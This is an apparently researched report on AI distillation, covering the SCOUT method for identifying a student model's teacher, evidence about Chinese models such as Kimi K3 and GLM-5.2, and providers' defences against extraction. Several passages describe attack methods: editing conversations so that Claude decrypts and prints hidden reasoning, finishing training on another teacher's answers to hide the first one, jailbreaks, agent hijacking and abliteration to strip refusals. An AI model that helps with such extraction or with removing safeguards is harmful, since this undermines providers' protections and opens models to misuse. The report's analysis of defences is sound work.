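For prompt $i$, $\delta_i$ is the distance between student $S$'s answer and the profile of candidate teacher $T_k$, and $\mu_i$ is the other candidates' average distance from that profile. The spread of those distances is $\sigma$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The lowest score marks the most likely teacher. For example, suppose a student is 0.28 away from GPT's profile and 0.30 from Claude's. If the other candidates average 0.29 from GPT's and 0.40 from Claude's, and the spread is 0.05 for both, the student scores −0.2 for GPT and −2 for Claude. SCOUT would pick Claude, although the student is slightly closer to GPT.

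Jang and colleagues first tried this on students that had just learned from a known teacher. They trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, of up to 4 billion parameters, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers. They kept only the students whose performance had improved, 19 in mathematics and 19 in conversation. The candidate list contained the three teachers and one model that had taught none of the students. SCOUT identified the right teacher for 18 of the 19 mathematics students and 15 of the 19 conversation students.

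Jang and colleagues then removed the true teacher from the list. SCOUT names no teacher if the two best scores are too close, and it correctly named none for any student in either subject. With only 19 students in each group, the true error rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The result also depended heavily on the share of patterns discarded. When the researchers discarded 25 per cent instead of 15, SCOUT wrongly named a teacher for at least 13 of the 19 mathematics students.

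The next test was closer to a real investigation, because developers usually keep training a model after distillation. It used 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT correctly identified R1 as the teacher from ten candidates for all 12, on both mathematics and conversation prompts. This is good evidence that a teacher's style can survive later training, although the 12 models are not independent cases because they descend from two closely related models.

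In that test, SCOUT had to name one of the ten candidates as the teacher. It correctly did not name R1 for the two original Qwen models, which had not learned from R1, but it still had to name another candidate. An investigator who used this version on Kimi K3 and listed only American models would therefore always get an American model as the result.

### How a later teacher hides an earlier one

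R1's style remained recognisable after reinforcement learning, but not after training on a different teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues further trained 18 student models, whose original teacher was known, on up to 800 answers from each of two other teachers separately, giving 36 cases.

| Answers from the new teacher | Cases that SCOUT attributed to the new teacher |
|---|---|
| 40 | 16 of 36 |
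| 80 | 29 of 36 |
| 120 | 33 of 36 |
| 200 | 36 of 36 |

They then checked whether any of the original teacher's style remained. In a similar experiment with 1,000 new answers, they removed the new teacher from the candidate list after training. SCOUT identified the original teacher in 6 of 18 cases, the number expected from random guessing among the three remaining candidates.

A company that had distilled Claude could therefore hide it from SCOUT with little effort by finishing the training on a few hundred answers from a model it was allowed to use. This may make its model worse at some tasks if the new teacher is weaker than the old one. The students' median score on school mathematics problems fell by 10.5 percentage points in that case, but rose by 14.3 points when the new teacher was stronger.

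The teacher is also harder to identify when the candidates include its close relatives. In another test, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models, but of only one after Jang and colleagues added six other R1-derived models to the candidate list. An older method, which compares a student with a copy from before distillation, still identified the teacher of six of the seven. Outsiders can use that method only if the earlier copy is public.

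This matters for the Chinese models because a model could pick up Claude's style from an open-weight model that was itself trained on Claude's answers. It might then appear to have been trained on Claude directly, even if its developer had never bought an answer from Anthropic.

A model's answers alone may not be enough to tell some training histories apart. Jang and colleagues prove that if two possible histories are equally likely, an investigator who sees only the answers can choose correctly at most $(1+d)/2$ of the time, whatever method they use. Here $d$ measures how much the distributions of answers produced by the two histories differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. With $d = 0.2$, the limit is 60 per cent.

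Jang and colleagues warn against treating a match as conclusive or a failure to find one as proof of innocence. They leave to future work tests against developers who deliberately try to evade detection.

### When developers say so themselves

Some developers openly describe training on another model's answers, so it doesn't have to be inferred. In a review published in The Straits Times, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese documents, including research, recruitment notices and government papers. It found companies building software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing the training material. Reuters does not say how many of the documents described the practice.

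The research papers give the clearest examples. They include a Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that used o1's answers and an Alibaba project that used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working together on programming problems, and then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

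Chinese government documents also encourage distillation, though they do not tell companies to use American models. In January 2026, eight agencies published a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation for industrial use. A factory could follow it using a Chinese teacher model, so the policy is weak evidence that companies distilled Claude or GPT.

The papers are strong evidence about the experiments they describe, but they don't establish what went into a company's main product. Shanghai Jiao Tong University used Alibaba's model as its student, which anyone could do because Alibaba had released the weights, so this isn't evidence of how Alibaba trained its own releases. The Meituan project produced a specialised model for organising agents.

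Alibaba's paper comes closest, because the company's own researchers trained models from its Qwen family. But a research team can train an experimental model without its data reaching the team that builds the flagship. The paper makes it more plausible that Alibaba would use answers from American models in a commercial model, but that model's technical report or training records would be much better evidence. Elon Musk's reported testimony was more direct, since it concerned how xAI trained its own models.

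Published admissions also give a skewed picture of who distils. Researchers are most likely to disclose the practice if they consider it normal, and a company facing American sanctions has good reason to keep quiet. Some developers outside China disclose it too. Jang and colleagues note that OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was trained partly on GPT-4o's answers.

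These disclosures help researchers check detection methods. Jang and colleagues could measure SCOUT's accuracy on public models only because the developers had named their teacher models. Before relying on such a method to judge Kimi K3, researchers could test it on the Qwen model that Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained on o1's answers.

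## How much capability was gained, and whether safeguards came with it

Suppose Moonshot's Kimi K3 solves 60 of 100 problems on some test. To find out how much of that score came from distilling Claude, an investigator would need a counterfactual, the score of a second K3 built by the same people on the same chips but without Claude's answers. Only Moonshot could produce that score. If it were 52, distillation would have added eight points.

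Open weights don't solve this problem, because they let outsiders run the K3 that exists but not the one Moonshot would otherwise have built. It is also unclear what that other model would have been trained on. Moonshot would very likely have found a substitute, perhaps by paying people to write solutions, reusing its own earlier models or turning to an open-weight teacher such as DeepSeek-R1, which produced strong student models in the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. For anyone hoping to slow Chinese developers by cutting off answers from American models, the relevant gain is the one over the best substitute, which is smaller than the gain over no data at all.

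Different causes also affect each other. Here are some invented scores for a single model:

| | Without foreign answers | With foreign answers |
|---|---|---|
| Few advanced chips | 40 | 52 |
| Many advanced chips | 55 | 60 |

The answers add 12 points for a developer with few chips but only 5 for a developer with many. Chips and answers together raise the score from 40 to 60, and distillation accounts for 12 of those 20 points if one counts the answers first, or 5 if one counts the chips first. These numbers assume that bought answers partly replace chips. If Anthropic is right that distillers need advanced chips to benefit, the answers would add more for the developer with many chips. Either way, calling distillation "the main reason" for a model's success means little without saying what it is being compared with.

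### Other explanations

Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for K3's capability. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that when Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, he also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors and used similar hardware in Thailand. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development. If these reports are right, distillation accounts for only part of K3's capability.

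Hiring probably explains less of Chinese developers' gains. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. It also notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese developers could still have caught up partly by reading published research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's main innovations, including reasoning models, and a competent team can reproduce a published idea without buying answers from those companies' models.

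Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled because independent developers struggle to get good training data. That explanation is plausible for those three but fits less well with Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, which runs huge shopping and cloud businesses and should have more data of its own than most.

### The main reason, or one factor

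The US official who spoke to Reuters called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while the two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. None of them gave a public estimate of its effect. All three have an interest in the answer, since a large effect would support American sanctions and a small one would protect the reputation of Chinese engineers.

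Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on the open Olmo models, tried to estimate the effect of distillation from Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives about 150 to 400 billion tokens. He wrote that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call it a crucial factor.

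Lambert gives two main reasons for caution. Adding a teacher model's answers to an existing training process is difficult, and researchers have often seen the student model get worse for no obvious reason. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which bought answers cannot replace. Based on published Chinese research, he thinks these companies have excellent systems for it.

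His figures are consistent with a larger effect than his conclusion suggests. Even his low estimate is more than seven times the size of the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, which had 20 billion tokens. But he assumes that each exchange is at least six times as long as the 1,500 tokens of output used in the worked example on MiniMax. If some of his tokens are earlier work that an agent sent again at every step, the amount of new text is much smaller.

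In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, up from 3.4 million in February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Under Lambert's assumptions, that would be 230 to 575 billion tokens for Moonshot alone. His view of DeepSeek's February figure still seems sound, but he based his view of Moonshot on a count that is now badly out of date.

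Lambert also describes distillation as a way to get more computing power. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips can pay for answers generated on someone else's chips. In that case, tighter chip controls would make distillation more valuable, as in the table of invented scores.

### Measures of the gap

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

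The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. The gap may therefore have shrunk by two or three months. But by late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* had cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average gap since 2023.

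Other measures of the gap make it look much smaller or larger. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, but near the top of a test a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI also compares open-weight with closed models, regardless of country, and since January 2026 the open models have been eight index points and four months behind on average. At the pace Epoch AI has measured for the frontier since late 2024, 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The eight-point gap and the four-month lag are compatible because the frontier moves in jumps. A closed model may have passed the open models' current score four months ago, and its successor may already be eight points higher.

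One would expect a steady lag of about half a year whether Chinese developers distil each American model soon after it appears or read the research, guess how the new model works and take half a year to build their own.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that some of the catching up is less impressive than it looks. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Publicly available? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
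|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

All three models score so close to full marks on science and mathematics that the tests can hardly separate them. The gap is largest on PortBench, which CAISI has not published, so no developer could have prepared for it. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.AI describes its coding ability as roughly between that of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

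One private test is limited evidence, and PortBench also puts GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.8, unlike SWE-bench Verified. Still, the result supports Lambert's view that Chinese developers treat public tests differently and so look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Distillation could add to this effect if the teacher model has memorised the tests, though developers can also tune their own models to them. If public tests exaggerate the progress, there is less of it for distillation, or anything else, to explain.

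### The Kimi K3 case

K3 is the strongest evidence that Chinese models do not always trail far behind American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by Arena, which evaluates AI models. K3 also placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, and it costs 40 per cent less.

This is also the case where the dates matter most. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it worldwide on 12 June, after Washington decided to block foreign access, as the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported. Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July, so it had been on sale for about three days in June and 15 in July when Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July.

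On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between methods of access. He did not publish the information. Hamit reports that some industry experts doubted that a model as new as Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities. A pseudonymous commentator on X, quoted by NDTV, claimed that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, but gave no evidence.

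The timing rules out the strongest version of the accusation, that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Fable's answers. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, and five weeks is too short to pretrain and finish a model of that size. But developers often keep adjusting a model in post-training while they evaluate it, and that stage can be quick.

To save 500,000 Fable answers of 2,000 tokens each during the three days in June, Moonshot would have needed to collect about two answers a second, a modest rate for a platform built to do so. If K3 uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, one training pass over those billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 13 minutes on the 1,000 chips assumed in the MiniMax example. Filtering the answers, training trial versions and testing them would take far longer, but Moonshot had more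 than a month between the suspension and K3's release. MiniMax reportedly switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which shows that a prepared company could start collecting almost at once.

Fable could have improved K3's coding or its work as an agent late in development, but it is unlikely to have been the main source of the model's abilities. Older Claude models are more likely sources. The US agencies also list Claude Opus 4.1 and several versions of Sonnet among Moonshot's teachers, and these had been available for months. The timing objection therefore applies only to the claim about Fable and doesn't rebut the broader claim that Moonshot distilled Claude.

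Moonshot had not publicly answered Kratsios when Hamit's article appeared on 23 July. Lin reports that the company attributes K3's improvement to the model's architecture, which may well explain much of it. But a better architecture does not rule out distillation, because it can also help a model learn more from a teacher model's answers.

Moonshot scheduled the release of K3's weights for 27 July. Open weights let outsiders see a model's size and design and test it for traces of a teacher model, but they don't include a list of the training data. Even a clear resemblance to Claude would not show that Fable was the teacher, because closely related teachers are hard to tell apart. When the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in September, their passage on Moonshot cited no test of the weights.

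### A clue from hacking tests

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested K3's hacking skills in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the American models could run any code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 could not do so in any.

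The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a developer training on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming but few of attacks. The resulting model would do well on general tests but poorly on this one, as K3 did.

GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. The agencies also accuse its developer, Z.AI, of distilling Claude and GPT, but CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, and its overall ability as similar to that of a six-month-old model. If filtered answers were the main cause, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind in hacking than in overall ability. Moonshot may instead have spent less effort training K3 for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI also call their assessment of K3 preliminary, and they estimated its overall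 hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

### DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars

The agencies' attack on DeepSeek's stated training cost raises the same question of how much the company got from others. The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its base model. According to PJ Media's *China’s $5.6 Million AI Miracle Just Got a Lot Less Miraculous* (2026), the report lists 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for the full training, which works out at about two dollars per chip-hour.

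DeepSeek's cost figure is a poor guide to the cost of developing such a model. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives points out that it leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments that DeepSeek needed to work out how to do the final run. Comparing the figure with an American company's entire development budget is therefore unfair, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

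The agencies object that the figure omits "the true cost" of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the correction is probably small. At the prices assumed for MiniMax, DeepSeek would have had to buy hundreds of billions of tokens of output to double its bill.

If they mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce equally good data itself, the correction could be enormous, because someone first had to develop GPT-4. The NSA seems to have this in mind when it says, in an announcement quoted by PJ Media, that distillation saves Chinese developers the cost of foundational research. That is a reasonable point about who paid for the progress, but no company adds the price of other people's research to its training bill, and American developers rely on published work too.

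The agencies' list of teacher models, some of which came out too late for the original R1, does not support their argument here either. DeepSeek published the V3 report in December 2024, before any of the listed Claude or Gemini models came out, so those models' answers could not have been used in the $5.6 million training run. Of the listed models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time, but the agencies would need to show how much DeepSeek took from them before anyone could correct the cost figure.

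### The delay to GLM-5.5

Chinese developers began to fall behind schedule in November 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil, which provided a rough test of the safeguards' effect. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. It missed the date partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report that The Business Times carried on 26 November. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

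These claims deserve some weight. If the sources are close to the companies, they gain little by suggesting that the companies' models depend on answers American providers refuse to sell them. But "partly" could mean a week or several months.

The new US rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, too late to explain the whole delay to a model due that month. But data centres may have begun turning Chinese customers away earlier, because Washington was already examining such rentals. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, and Reuters's source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Since the rule took effect, both access to chips and safeguards have affected the schedule.

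Kyle Chan thinks obstacles to distillation mainly slow updates, while limits on computing power slow flagship models. Z.AI released an update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while its flagship was late. By Chan's rough test, this suggests that Z.AI's main obstacle was a shortage of computing power, though GLM-5.4 might have been better or earlier with more answers from American models to train on.

Chips are not a simple explanation for Z.AI either. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin's outlet that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.AI has been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Z.AI has also partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. That should partly protect it from the rule, but moving a huge training run to unfamiliar hardware can also cause delays, as can ordinary engineering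 problems.

Moonshot also did not lose all access to American models' answers. It has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta instead, so its delay would show only the effect of losing the models it preferred. An outsider could learn more by comparing two Chinese developers with similar chips, one that had distilled heavily and one that had not, before and after the safeguards improved, but nobody outside the companies knows enough about their training data to choose the pair.

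Tom's Hardware estimates that the gap could grow to nine months if safeguards hold Chinese developers back further. Recent scores are inconclusive. In late November, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores, and American developers had released stronger models.

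### Do safeguards transfer?

Kratsios's April memo also claimed that distillation campaigns allow those behind them to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, ASIS International reported. But Claude's safeguards mostly don't transfer to a model trained on its answers, so there are few to strip.

A provider trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that check prompts and answers and block some of them. A distiller receives neither the teacher's weights nor its classifiers. The student can learn to refuse only if the training data include refusals, and a developer collecting solutions to programming problems will probably discard those as failed answers. Further training can also weaken refusals the student had already learned. A distilled model may therefore have weak safeguards even if its developer did not intend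 to remove any.

The developer can fix weak safeguards by adding its own safety training before release. If it doesn't, that is its choice, and it could have made the same choice with a model trained entirely on its own data.

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 gives the most detailed picture of a recent Chinese model:

- On 30 openly malicious hacking requests, GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still did so when CAISI used a public jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.
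- On 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.
- None of the 31 publicly available agent-hijacking attacks succeeded. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document to make the model act against its user.

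GLM-5.2 has some safeguards, even though the agencies accuse its developer, Z.AI, of distilling billions of tokens. Z.AI may have trained the safeguards itself, or the model may have picked up some refusals from a teacher model. Either way, distillation does not have to leave a model without safeguards.

The comparison with American models is also less direct because CAISI tested them with the classifiers that ordinary customers encounter, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.AI might use in its online service. Part of the difference therefore comes from classifiers, which a student model could not have learned from Claude's answers.

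CAISI's capability tests show how much the classifiers matter. CAISI tested versions of the American models with the separate protections switched off but the models' trained refusals still in place. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent on ExploitBench under these conditions, so its trained refusals did not stop it from developing attacks. A student model that copied Opus 4.8 perfectly, including its refusals, could presumably do the same. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such work, but this is little evidence of whether Moonshot removed any safeguards.

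There is better evidence that developers choose their safeguards. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported both security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models. A company that can teach a model to avoid questions about party leaders, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek tried to do with Claude's help, can also teach it to refuse help with a pathogen.

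These evaluations can't isolate the effect of distillation, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have all been accused of it. CAISI would need a comparable Chinese model whose developer had not distilled anything. A laboratory could run a cleaner test by training two copies of one model, one on a teacher model's answers and the other on human-written answers to the same questions, and counting how often each refuses. Training a third copy on the teacher's refusals as well as its answers would show whether safeguards can transfer when a developer wants them to.

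Safeguards on open-weight models may not last long, because users who run such a model themselves can remove its refusals. One method, abliteration, alters the weights to suppress them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. When refusals can be removed, a model's ability matters more than whether it refuses. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own once someone gave it network access, though their simulation had no active defenders.

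## What providers can do by themselves

Anthropic can close an account whose traffic looks suspicious without proving that the account belongs to Moonshot, that anyone trained a model on the answers, or that the model improved. Refusing service therefore requires less evidence than any other response to distillation. But honest customers can look suspicious too, and they have less chance to defend themselves than they would in court.

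### Accounts and limits

A provider can ask new customers to prove who they are, and the US agencies want it to check more strictly. When Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the burden fell on students, independent researchers and new companies, who often have the least paperwork. An identity check also confirms only who opened an account, so a reseller can get around it by paying people to open accounts with their own passports.

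Usage limits make each account less valuable to a distiller, but a distiller can open more accounts, while an honest programmer usually has one. At only ten queries a day each, the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have produced the same 16 million exchanges in about 67 days. That limit would make Claude useless for most programming. The agencies suggest looking more closely at single subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company, according to Help Net Security. This could expose a shared login, but it could also flag a developer who leaves an agent running overnight.

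Closing accounts hurts a distiller most when it happens fast. If a provider cuts the average life of an account from 30 days to two hours, the distiller needs 360 times as many accounts to collect data at the same rate. Anthropic says it now sometimes bans accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. But a ban that fast may also cut off an innocent customer from a tool its business depends on before anyone has reviewed the case.

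These controls did not stop the campaigns in 2026. Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. That is about 12 times the February figure, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

### Chinese-owned customers abroad

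The three main American providers have different rules for Chinese-owned companies that operate outside mainland China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared the rules after the reports about sales to Singapore subsidiaries.

| Provider | Hong Kong | Chinese-owned companies in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sells, under a policy that forbids distillation | Sells, under the same policy |
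| OpenAI | Restricts access | Accepts some, if it thinks it can enforce its safeguards there |
| Anthropic | Restricts access | Refuses |

Anthropic can apply its rule without judging a customer's behaviour, but the rule excludes a Singapore shipping firm with a Chinese parent company and no interest in training models. Google and OpenAI can keep that firm as a customer, though they have to detect distillation after it starts, when the distiller already has some of the answers.

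A ban on Chinese-owned customers works only if the provider can find out who owns them. The Atlantic Council compares this problem to that of spyware companies, which set up subsidiaries in new countries to escape export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, reached European customers this way. A Chinese developer could also buy through a new company whose ownership is hard to trace. The Atlantic Council wants every reseller and business customer in the chain to disclose its owners. This would help a provider enforce its ban but would add paperwork for every honest company in the chain.

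### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also withhold the reasoning trace, the part of a model's output that distillers seem to want most. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning of its o-series models, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4, according to Libon and colleagues.

Customers lose information when a provider shows them only a summary of a model's reasoning. An engineer who wants to know why a model rejected a design may need a step that the summary left out. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that summaries can also introduce false statements and obscure important steps.

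If a provider hides the reasoning trace, a distiller still gets the final answers and can ask the model to write a new explanation, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. Some distillers also try to extract the original trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. However, OpenAI designed the attacks itself, and a real distiller may think of others.

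### What Anthropic changed in autumn 2026

Anthropic made a similar claim on 12 October. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods protect Claude's reasoning, detect attempts to extract it and close networks of accounts faster.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains the change that affects developers most. When a customer's software holds a long conversation with Claude, the API returns the reasoning for each turn as an encrypted block. The software can't read the block, but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Anthropic says distillers had been altering the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now returns an error if the conversation before any block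 has been changed.

Honest developers also edit earlier messages. They may shorten a long conversation to save money, insert a reminder or change an agent's tools. They can now either rewrite their software or tell the API to drop the affected reasoning. Dropping it lets the request through but can make Claude produce many more tokens. Anthropic offers its own features for shortening conversations and changing tools, but both are still in beta.

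Anthropic introduced the check in stages. It applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most distillation among new accounts. The exemption for older accounts probably makes them more valuable to resellers.

Two other changes limit where the reasoning can be used. On four of these models, Claude can read a reasoning block only for the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller cannot simply move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Otherwise, a distiller could get the reasoning from a strong model and attack its protection on a weak one.

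Anthropic also runs two classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic puts their false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, a company that sends 100,000 innocent requests a day could still have nearly 100 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but innocent customers may also pay for answers they never received.

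Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a reduction of 90 to 99 per cent. The figure doesn't cover ordinary answers, which can also train a student model. Anthropic made the measurement on its own platform and can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers have switched to a method it doesn't recognise, Anthropic would record a fall even though they were still extracting reasoning tokens.

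Reuters's sources on Moonshot and Z.AI said that safeguards had slowed both companies, which gives the claim some outside support. But Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, so a provider can protect its own model without doing much to stop distillation overall.

Providers also lose money by turning distillers away. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic says it refused revenue on trillions of tokens. Even at 3 dollars per million tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in 3 million dollars. A provider that is short of money might be tempted to check less closely for distillation.

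### Answers that teach a student less

A provider could leave the reasoning visible but change it so that a student model learns less from it. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling, which shifts the teacher model's choice of words towards those that would make a student worse. Xu and colleagues later adapted the method for their fingerprint.

As with the fingerprint, the provider uses a small stand-in for the student, here with weights $\phi$. It measures the stand-in's loss $\ell$ on a set of problems and calculates the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\phi)$, the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Moving the weights a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction produces a slightly worse copy. For each possible next token $t$, the provider compares the probability $q$ that the two copies give it:

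$$\Delta_t = \frac{\log q_{\phi+\varepsilon g}(t) - \log q_{\phi}(t)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the worse copy gives the token a higher probability, $\Delta_t$ is positive. Training on that token would push a student towards the worse copy, so $\Delta_t$ estimates how much the token would raise the student's loss. The provider adds it to the teacher's own score for the token, $z_t$:

$$p(t) \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta_t\right)$$

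Here $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher answers normally. Suppose it would normally output "so" 60 per cent of the time and "perhaps" 40 per cent. If $\lambda\Delta_t$ is −0.2 for "so" and +0.2 for "perhaps", the teacher outputs each about half the time.

The defence also makes the teacher worse. Libon and colleagues report that on school mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell by about 40 per cent when the teacher's fell by 20 per cent. That is a much better trade-off than simply making the teacher's choices more random, but few customers would pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy. A provider would probably use the method only on accounts it already suspected of distillation.

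Even this trade-off assumes a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that most tests of such defences made the same assumption. When they repeated the experiment with more capable distillers, a defence's apparent success depended on what the distiller could do. Ordinary cleaning of the collected answers, with no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, already made the student significantly better. The number of queries a distiller can make and the features the API offers also matter.

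Libon and colleagues have shown that a good result against a passive distiller is weak evidence that a defence protects a model. They worry that companies and regulators will rely on such results and neglect better defences. They tested only one defence, with small models, so they have not shown that all such defences fail.

### Changes that are hard to notice

Antidistillation sampling can leave ungrammatical sentences and repeated words in a reasoning trace. These annoy customers and help a distiller recognise the altered traces. Hartman and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game in which the provider moves first and may make only changes that are hard to detect. In simplified form, the provider's goal is:

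$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{B}} \; \min_{A \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(A(D)\big)$$

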